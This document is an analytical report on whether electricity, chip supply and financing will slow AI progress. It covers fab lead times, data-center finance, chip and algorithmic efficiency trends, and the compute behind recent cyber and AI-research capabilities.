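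TSMC is expanding faster than ever. It is building and equipping about 20 fabs at once, up from the usual four or five, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company raised its investment budget for the year to $60–64 billion. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that developing a new generation of chip technology, building the capacity and reaching full production now takes five to seven years.

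Adding capacity for an existing technology takes less time. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) puts the time to build a fab at two to three years and forecasts tight supply for about three. A new 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, Taiwan, should start volume production in the first half of 2027. According to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of TSMC's October investor conference, a fab in Arizona should follow in the third quarter of 2027, another in Tainan in the first half of 2028, and one in Japan by the end of 2028. Until then, TSMC is converting older production lines. An electrical transformer takes about as long to get, so a developer that solves its power problem in 2027 may still be unable to get chips.

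Rough totals suggest that the supplies of chips and power are close to balanced. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all companies combined had sold by the end of 2025. Those chips would need about 20 GW of IT power at Colossus 2's current computing per megawatt, or about 9 GW at the higher ratio planned for Meta's Hyperion. Sightline's forecast implies 8 to 11 GW of new data centers in 2026, out of at least 16 GW planned. These figures are too uncertain to show whether chips or power is scarcer, but neither seems to have a big surplus. More power would therefore speed up AI only until developers ran out of chips, which might be soon.

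Direct evidence of idle chips is mixed. CSIS reports that some companies lack enough power for their chips, but at CoreWeave the time between receiving hardware and earning money from it fell from about three months in May 2025 to weeks by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, which shows that compute is scarce but not why.

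### Why bigger investments take longer

Edelman and Ho's argument for a slowdown begins with investors. Increasing a developer's compute a thousandfold would raise its cost at least a thousandfold, and nobody knows what the resulting models would earn. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho therefore expect investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait to see what it earns, and then decide whether to fund another.

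Each round takes at least as long as its lead time, measured from planning a new model to releasing it. The lead time depends on what the developer has to buy or build.

| What the developer must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
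| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Greatly expand an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

A developer can rent a thousand chips within days, but buying 10,000 took Meta six months. A fab owner who wants to expand waits 12 to 18 months for machines, mostly from ASML, and then needs time to install them and raise the share of working chips. Construction alone takes about three years for a new fab, and permits can add more time.

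Edelman and Ho estimate from this table that every tenfold increase in compute lengthens the lead time by about a year. In 2025 OpenAI probably had just over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 if lead times lengthen.

The five-year delay depends on whether each round of investment must finish before the next begins. A trillion dollars is about 67 times $15 billion, or a little less than two tenfold steps, so adding one year per step would delay the cluster by less than two years. The delay is longer if each yearly increase of 2.2 times is a separate round that starts only when the last has finished. Since 2.2 times is about a third of a tenfold step, the first round takes four months longer than before, the second eight months longer, and so on. Over five rounds, the delays total about five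 years, which matches the published estimate. If the rounds overlap, the total delay will be much closer to two years.

Edelman and Ho are confident only about the direction of the effect, and they give several reasons to doubt its size. If tests of AI models become better at predicting economic value, investors might not have to wait for a product to judge what it will earn. Companies can start applying for permits before they have the money. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes two years, and a government could shorten construction further with enough money and political will. Robots and AI planning tools might help too. In one passage they also consider that each tenfold increase might add only four months to lead times instead of eight, although their main estimate is a year.

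### What developers have spent since

Spending has so far grown faster than 2.2 times a year. OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025, and growth of 2.2 times would have brought that to $29 billion by mid-2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at three times a year and Anthropic's at four. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

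Construction has also been quicker than Edelman and Ho's examples suggested. They expected Hyperion to pass 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now projects that it will reach about that size in early 2028, roughly two years sooner.

Investors also did not have to wait long for returns. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. That April, the company signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts while work continued on data centers it had announced five months earlier. Overlapping projects in this way reduces the accumulated delay.

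The forecast may still turn out to be right, only later. OpenAI and Anthropic could grow so quickly partly because they started with little of the world's compute. At the end of 2025 they used 15 to 20% of what was in operation, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. Epoch AI calculates that two companies with a 20% share, whose compute quadruples each year while the world total triples, would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on they could grow little faster than the industry. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centers every year, from a level already approaching $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

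Until then, a shortage of power or chips affects companies unequally, because the leading developers can outbid other users for data centers that already have both. In 2026 Anthropic rented the whole of xAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave Anthropic more compute without requiring a new power plant. An industry-wide shortage could therefore hold back smaller AI companies for some years before it did much to slow the development of the most capable models.

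### Who pays for the data centers

Until recently the largest cloud companies paid for data centers out of their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared this cash flow with capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle. Spending was growing by about 70% a year and cash flow by 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though a different starting point for the cash flow trend moves that date by about a quarter in either direction. Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow, while Microsoft's would not until 2028.

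A company that crosses that line can still build by using savings, borrowing or selling shares. All five companies were still profitable, and The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. But the companies now depend more on the willingness of lenders and investors to fund them.

Anthropic's experience suggests that lenders will fund even a young company on a large scale. In November 2025, with annualized revenue below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion program of American data centers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the program. About $34.5 billion of it is for a company created for the deal to buy more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion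 of the debt. Another $15.2 billion is for five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power, where Google partly guarantees the rent.

Lenders worried enough to charge 8.5% on the $4.5 billion of debt that Broadcom doesn't support, compared with 5.75% on most of the debt that it does. Part of the difference is that the lenders without Broadcom's support are also repaid last. They still lent the money, and Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers.

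This is good evidence about Anthropic in early 2026, when the companies arranged much of the debt, but weaker evidence about what lenders will do at several times the scale. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW through 2028. At the price of the first deal, the chips alone could cost almost $700 billion, and lenders will start to doubt suppliers' guarantees if they grow too large. The Information says that capital, not compute, has become the main bottleneck, and cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that 1 GW can cost as much as $50 billion. It had been talking to finance executives at the smaller cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which have less cash than Google or Microsoft.

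In the autumn of 2026, investors became more cautious. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5, and an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported. According to Reuters, investors doubted that AI spending would pay off and worried about how companies would finance it. They also feared that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

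It is too early to see any effect on compute. Anthropic's lenders release their money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, so a loan agreed in the spring of 2026 still pays for chips in 2027. In mid-October, before the November fall, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported that TSMC had left its investment budget unchanged and expected to spend more in the following years. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) said chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers cut back.

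A fall in investment would delay AI, possibly by more than a turbine shortage would. But it would also relieve the power shortage, because developers would cancel projects and leave the queue for grid connections while utilities finished plants they had already started. It would then be wrong to attribute the whole slowdown to limited electricity.

### China has the power but not the chips

China is short of AI chips rather than electricity, the reverse of the United States. It added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in a single year, but Epoch AI finds that since 2022 only about 10% of the world's AI compute has ended up in China, even counting the chips China makes itself, compared with about 72% in the United States. If electricity alone determined where AI compute was built, China would have the most.

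Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, a region with cheap electricity. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the site had 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. The table uses the site's figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and the most recent figures for Colossus 2, which lower the share to between 5% and 6%.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
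|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,475,000 |
| IT power | 170 MW | 1,250 MW |
| H100-equivalents per MW | about 480 | 1,180 |

Horinger gets about 40% as much computing from each megawatt as Colossus 2. To match Colossus 2 with the same Huawei chips, it would need about 3.1 GW. China could probably supply that much power, but Huawei would have much more trouble supplying the chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Matching Colossus 2 would take 20 months of that production.

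High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the scarcest part for Chinese AI chipmakers. American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and Chinese companies are only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory instead, and more than a quarter depend on foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by the end of 2025. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects memory to become less of a problem after that, and the weakness of Huawei's chips to matter more.

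China's example shows that plentiful electricity is not enough to produce plentiful compute, but American developers could still be short of electricity because they can buy the chips that China can't. Chips also don't explain every difference between the Horinger and Memphis sites. Huawei began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023 and opened the first building in June 2025, taking far longer than xAI did in Memphis. About 76% of server racks in the surrounding district are reportedly in use. A chip shortage could explain the empty racks, but so could weak demand or a lack of money. Horinger is also only one site, and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, is planning one of about 1 GW elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

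Looser export controls would help separate the effects of chips and power. CFR, an American think tank, estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so at the world's average power per H100-equivalent, three million would need about 4.5 GW. That is around 1% of the generating capacity China added in a single year.

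## How fast capability per unit of energy is rising

Shortages of power, chips and money all limit how much compute developers can add. But developers get more capability from each gigawatt-hour every year, because newer chips do more arithmetic per unit of energy and better algorithms need less arithmetic to get the same result. Researchers have measured the gains in chip efficiency fairly well. Algorithms seem to be improving several times faster, but estimates of their progress vary widely, and a power shortage might slow that progress too.

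### Computing per unit of electricity

The energy efficiency of leading AI hardware doubles about every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). In 2024, the most efficient chips for 16-bit arithmetic were Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, and Nvidia's H100, at up to 1.4 × 10^12. A joule is the energy one watt delivers in a second.

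The growth records for the largest data centers imply a similar gain, about 43% a year. The two figures are not fully independent, because Epoch AI made both estimates and calculates a site's computing capacity from the rated speed of its chips. Efficiency may rise faster at some future sites. Meta's Hyperion should get about 2.2 times as much computing from each megawatt in early 2028 as Colossus 2 gets now, while a gain of 40% a year would give about 1.5 times as much.

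Experts disagree about where the gains come from. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, credits larger numbers of transistors, other manufacturing improvements and designs specialized for AI. According to a National Academies publication, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, attributes the big gains of the past decade to storing each number in fewer bits, from 32 down to as few as 4, rather than to smaller transistors. Fewer bits allow much simpler circuits, and in the ideal case, halving the number of bits cuts the energy of a multiplication to a quarter.

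*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a finding that graphics chips doing 32-bit arithmetic doubled their energy efficiency every 2.7 years, a gain of 29% a year. None of that gain came from shorter number formats. Specialized designs and shorter formats could explain why leading AI chips have improved faster. The gain from shorter formats can't last long, though, because a 4-bit number has few bits left to remove.

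Better memory saves energy because moving data takes far more energy than calculating with it. By the paper's figures, reading one 16-bit number from external memory takes about 80 trillionths of a joule, roughly 500 times as much as one 16-bit operation. Designers can therefore save a lot of power by placing memory closer to the processor or by using each number many times once the chip has read it.

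Better cooling offers smaller gains. Cooling adds 20 to 40% to the power a site's IT equipment uses, so eliminating it would allow at most 40% more computing with the same electricity, which is how much chips improve in a year.

### How far chips can still improve

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated the most efficient that conventional chips could ever become. CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips, which represent information as electric charge and turn that energy into heat each time a transistor switches. In such a chip, an operation uses energy in two main ways:

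energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per unit length × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The first part is the energy used to switch transistors, and the second is the energy used to charge the wires between them. A wire's capacitance is how much charge it takes up per volt.

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and storing a bit reliably probably takes 10 to 100 times more. The researchers chose a plausible range for every term in the equation and sampled many combinations. Their central estimate of the ceiling was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit operation needs about 16 times the energy of a four-bit one, so the ceiling is equivalent to 2.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency.

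If energy efficiency rises 40% a year, a 207-fold gain takes about 16 years. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, so chips would reach the ceiling around 2038, about 12 years from now. The ceiling is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction, so the date could be anywhere from 2033 to 2043. The comparison holds precision constant, so using fewer than 16 bits would bring further gains.

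Progress could slow long before chips reach the ceiling. A 2022 industry roadmap, which the researchers used for some of their ranges, projected that by 2037 the spacing between transistor gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometers and the supply voltage would fall from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts. If wires shorten in proportion to the spacing, these changes would reduce the energy needed to charge them by about 40%, which equals less than two years of progress at the present rate.

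Chip designers could find larger savings in the circuits around the arithmetic. The H100 has roughly 50,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs in a clock cycle, about ten times as many as a bare multiplier needs. But even if designers removed all that overhead and the roadmap's other projections came true, efficiency at a fixed precision would rise only about 17-fold between 2022 and 2037, or 21% a year. The researchers consider the roadmap pessimistic about how small transistors can get.

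The ceiling applies only to conventional chips. Optical, analog and reversible chips could in principle exceed it. Reversible chips recover energy instead of releasing it as heat, but they are very hard to build. Real chips may never get close to the ceiling, because the estimate counts mainly the wires inside the arithmetic unit and leaves out most of the energy used to read memory.

None of this matters much for a power shortage in the next few years. If efficiency keeps improving at its present rate, a given supply of electricity will run almost four times as much computing at the end of 2030 as it does today.

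### How researchers infer algorithmic progress

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it by comparing models of different ages. If a new model reaches an old model's score with a third of the training compute, they attribute the saving to better methods, which usually include better training data.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied this approach to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold each year, or 22,000-fold over the period. This was the standard estimate for some time, but it covers only the first stage of training and stops before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

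Extending the comparison to newer models is difficult because tests wear out. A benchmark that was hard for a 2023 model may be trivial for a 2025 one, so few tests can compare the two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

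Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms. Estimating k required models that differed in size but not in method. Three such families had enough data, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who kept the old algorithms would have needed about six times as much compute, e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), to match one year's improvement.

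This estimate rests on only three model families. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold gain each year and Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold gain, while the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. The central estimate rose to ninefold when they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models.

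The sixfold figure is consistent with how fast training compute has grown. The best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, of which algorithms would explain about 0.3. Compute would have had to grow about 4.5-fold a year to explain the rest, and EPRI reports four- to fivefold annual growth for the largest training runs since 2018. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, capability would rise a little more than half as fast as before.

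### Cheaper answers and cheaper training

The fastest widely quoted estimate of efficiency gains is based on price. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

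This is the price of running a finished model, so it is weak evidence of the cost of creating a more capable one. It also depends on more than algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips provide about 49% more computing power per dollar each year. Dividing the 13-fold annual fall in price by 1.49 leaves an 8.7-fold annual fall due to everything else, including smaller models, busier chips and lower profit margins. Margins probably matter most when a capability is new. The price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

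*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The estimate is based on the models that reached each level with the least training compute. This method can exaggerate progress if the first model to reach a level used compute wastefully, because any competently trained successor then looks like a breakthrough. A follower can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, and the small model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the larger one. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained this way.

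| Source | What becomes cheaper | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Training to a given performance, 2012 to 2023 | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Training to a given capability, judged from leading models | About 6 times (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Matching a capability that another model already has | 16 to 60 times |
| Roodman and Bye | Running a model that reaches a given score | 13 times |

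The threefold and sixfold estimates are the most relevant to when a dangerous capability first appears. The catch-up rate is more relevant to how soon a developer with little electricity could reproduce that capability, and the price is more relevant to how many copies of a system with it people could afford to run.

Other estimates are closer to the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a 2025 guess by Amodei of about fourfold a year and an estimate of about threefold a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The second estimate is based on the prices of open models, where competition keeps margins low, and excludes the effect of cheaper hardware.

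### What Anthropic has disclosed

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that better algorithms have recently mattered more than larger training runs. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated capability growth in recent years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, at most about a quarter of what xAI used for Grok 3 in early 2025.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that some of these models advanced the frontier and that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. The remarks appear in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese news article from IT之家. Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its figures may not be typical.

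A training run of that size uses little electricity by the industry's standards. With H100 chips at 30% utilization, 10^26 FLOP would take about 165 gigawatt-hours, including cooling and other equipment. That is about 0.1% of what AI-focused data centers used in 2025, and a 1 GW power plant produces that much in a week. Newer chips would need less electricity for the same run.

Some of the improvement came from reinforcement learning after the first stage of training. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

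METR's finding that AI had helped Anthropic double its pace of improvement supports the same conclusion. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. METR warned that the acceleration might apply only to tasks that are easy to grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

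### The compute behind better algorithms

Anthropic needs a lot of compute even though its training runs are small. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents from xAI, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. Most of Anthropic's compute must therefore go to serving customers and to research other than final training runs.

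At the developers Epoch AI has studied, final training runs use less than a quarter of R&D compute. Much of the rest goes to experiments, in which researchers train small models with and without a new idea, then test the promising ideas on larger models. A power shortage would limit these experiments.

AI assistants can't fully replace these experiments. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that the assistants make engineering about 1.6 times as fast but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the work and researchers still need compute to test their ideas. METR's estimate for Anthropic is much higher, although it covers a narrower set of tasks. If AI systems become much better at choosing experiments, the same compute will produce more discoveries. How large this gain could be is one of the main disagreements among people who build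 forecasting models.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some algorithms are valuable only to a developer with a lot of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They reversed individual improvements in a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same quality. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements they tested, including the change of architecture described below, together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Adding other studies' estimates for changes they hadn't tested still left the total gain under 100-fold.

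Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the missing gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older design for language models, to transformers, which nearly all current models use. The advantage of transformers grows with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of quality, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that the switch to early transformers contributed a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training text contributed a factor of 3.7, and the remaining changes contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give about 3,400, which is much closer to 22,000 than the estimate from the small experiments.

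If this is right, part of what looked like steady algorithmic progress came from growth in compute, which increased the benefit of a few inventions. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including energy constraints, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress". Developers short of compute could also miss good ideas, since a method that works only at large scale looks unremarkable in a small test.

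The earlier study looked for such an effect and found it negligible, but compute and algorithms improved together in its historical data, which made the effect hard to detect. Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the two separately. But none of their models had more than 29 million parameters, and they got the factor of 352 by extending a fitted curve far beyond those models. They also covered no inventions after 2023 and left out reinforcement learning, the source of much of the recent improvement.

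*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this dependence with a simple formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Once the quality of the available algorithms (A) is larger than training compute (T), better algorithms add nothing until the developer has more compute. Even an AI that invented much better algorithms would then have to wait for more chips and power.

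But the paper also offers another explanation for the historical pattern. Developers may have focused on methods that suit large scale because their compute was growing quickly. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that help at their existing scale. Anthropic's 2026 models fit this explanation better than the extreme formula, because they improved without very large training runs. These models do not show that algorithms can improve without more compute for experiments, since Anthropic's total compute was growing rapidly at the time.

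The difference greatly affects how long a delay lasts. Suppose a capability needs ten times today's effective compute, and the power available for AI stops growing instead of doubling every year, while hardware still improves by 40% a year. The last two rows assume that the freeze also halves the pace of algorithmic progress.

| Algorithmic progress | Power doubles yearly | Power frozen | Delay |
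|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 years | 6.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 3 times a year | 1.1 years | 1.6 years | 6 months |
| 6 times a year | 0.8 years | 1.1 years | 3 months |
| 3 times a year, halved by the freeze | 1.1 years | 2.6 years | 18 months |
| 6 times a year, halved by the freeze | 0.8 years | 1.9 years | 13 months |

In every case, a capability that needed a hundredfold gain would take twice as long to reach as one that needed a tenfold gain, and the delay would also double. Even a total freeze, which is much harsher than anything the construction records suggest, would delay a tenfold gain by well under two years, unless algorithmic progress slowed by much more than half.

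### Why efficiency has not reduced demand

This progress has not reduced AI's electricity use. AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025, while chips became about 40% more efficient, so computing roughly doubled. Developers are also spending more on compute, even though the price of a given answer falls 13-fold a year.

One reason is that when a task becomes cheap, customers use AI for it more often, and many move on to newer models that can do harder things. The National Academies publication notes that companies are using more models in medicine, science and entertainment, and that the models have become more complicated and take more steps.

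Some advances in algorithms also move energy use from training to inference. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models improved capability as much as a tenfold increase in compute for the first stage of training would have. These models score higher by writing out long chains of reasoning, so each answer takes much more computing. A developer can then train a capable model with less electricity but needs more to serve it to millions of people.

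Developers have their own reasons to use the compute they save. A company that learns to train a model with half the compute can use the other half for more experiments, and it has little choice if its competitors are doing the same.

Rising demand makes a power shortage more likely, but efficiency gains still help during a shortage. If the electricity supply were fixed, more demand would raise the price of compute and customers would give up the uses they valued least, but each megawatt would still yield more computing every year.

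## Which dangerous capabilities have already appeared, and on how much compute

By late 2026, AI systems could find weaknesses in cryptography that experts had missed and complete some research tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. An electricity shortage can no longer delay those abilities. Two developers had also added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help someone build a biological weapon. The evidence on loss of control is more limited. Training compute is often secret, but running the models took far less than a gigawatt in every case that anyone can estimate.

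### Cyberattack

HAWK is a method of signing digital messages, designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, using roughly $100,000 of computing at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

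HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers knew that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would make an attack easier, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice until Mythos Preview did. Breaking the smallest version had seemed to need about 2^64 steps and now needs about 2^38, which is 67 million times fewer. The larger versions are still impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK. Leiden University, which employs some of HAWK's designers, acknowledges the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

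The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on organizing the work. Someone with similar skills and access to the model could presumably do the same, and would need little electricity. According to theCUBE Research, energy is about 7% of a data center's cost. If the $100,000 covered Anthropic's costs, at most about $7,000 paid for electricity. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, $7,000 buys 84 megawatt-hours. Over 60 hours, that is an average of 1.4 MW, and Colossus 2 has almost 900 times as much power.

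Training the model took much more compute. Kaplan's figure of under 10^26 FLOP applies to most of Anthropic's 2026 models, though Mythos Preview may be an exception. Even if it took 10^27 FLOP, the 200,000 chips that xAI had at its first Memphis site in March 2025 could have finished the run in a little over six months. That site had 300 MW of power, so the run would not need a gigawatt. A newer site would be faster.

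Mythos Preview also improved an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES scrambles a message in ten rounds, and cryptographers study weaker versions to judge how safe the full one is. The model made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still useless in practice, because the victim would have to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker. Finding it cost about the same as finding the HAWK attack. The model had the main idea within days, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. Anthropic writes that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. Most American data centers wait more than a year for a grid connection.

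Flaws in ordinary software are a more immediate danger. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview could find and exploit them in almost every program its researchers tried. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in November that the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and credited most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of them, but if that share stays the same, defenders face about twice as many attacks when the number of flaws doubles.

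### Automated AI research

METR's main measure of AI ability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, then fits a curve that relates their times to each model's success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the tasks are self-contained, mostly involve software, and have clear criteria for success. The people METR timed were also new to each project. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

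In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a time horizon of about one hour, and that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. By May the tests were too easy for the best models, and METR marked all its readings above 16 hours as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) used harder tasks and found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

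The growth rate is more certain than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human completion times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. A tenfold gain in time horizon is also harder at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI systems have almost as little trouble with half-hour tasks as with two-minute ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

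Models do worse when a task needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and that its staff found none of the results useful.

Real research is also harder than METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The tasks they complete about half the time are therefore roughly a tenth as long as METR's 27 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks would give task lengths 33 to 41 times as long.

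Part of the gap comes from whom METR timed, since experts who know a project can work up to ten times as fast as newcomers. This difference in speed could explain nearly all of the gap at 50% success, but not at 80%. AI systems can therefore do a lot of research work, but people still have to check it and redo much of it.

#### How much faster research has become

Even unreliable agents can speed up research. METR estimated that Anthropic had doubled its pace, based on an 11-week study by four researchers. Scores on Anthropic's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the best unreleased model said it made them about 12 times as productive.

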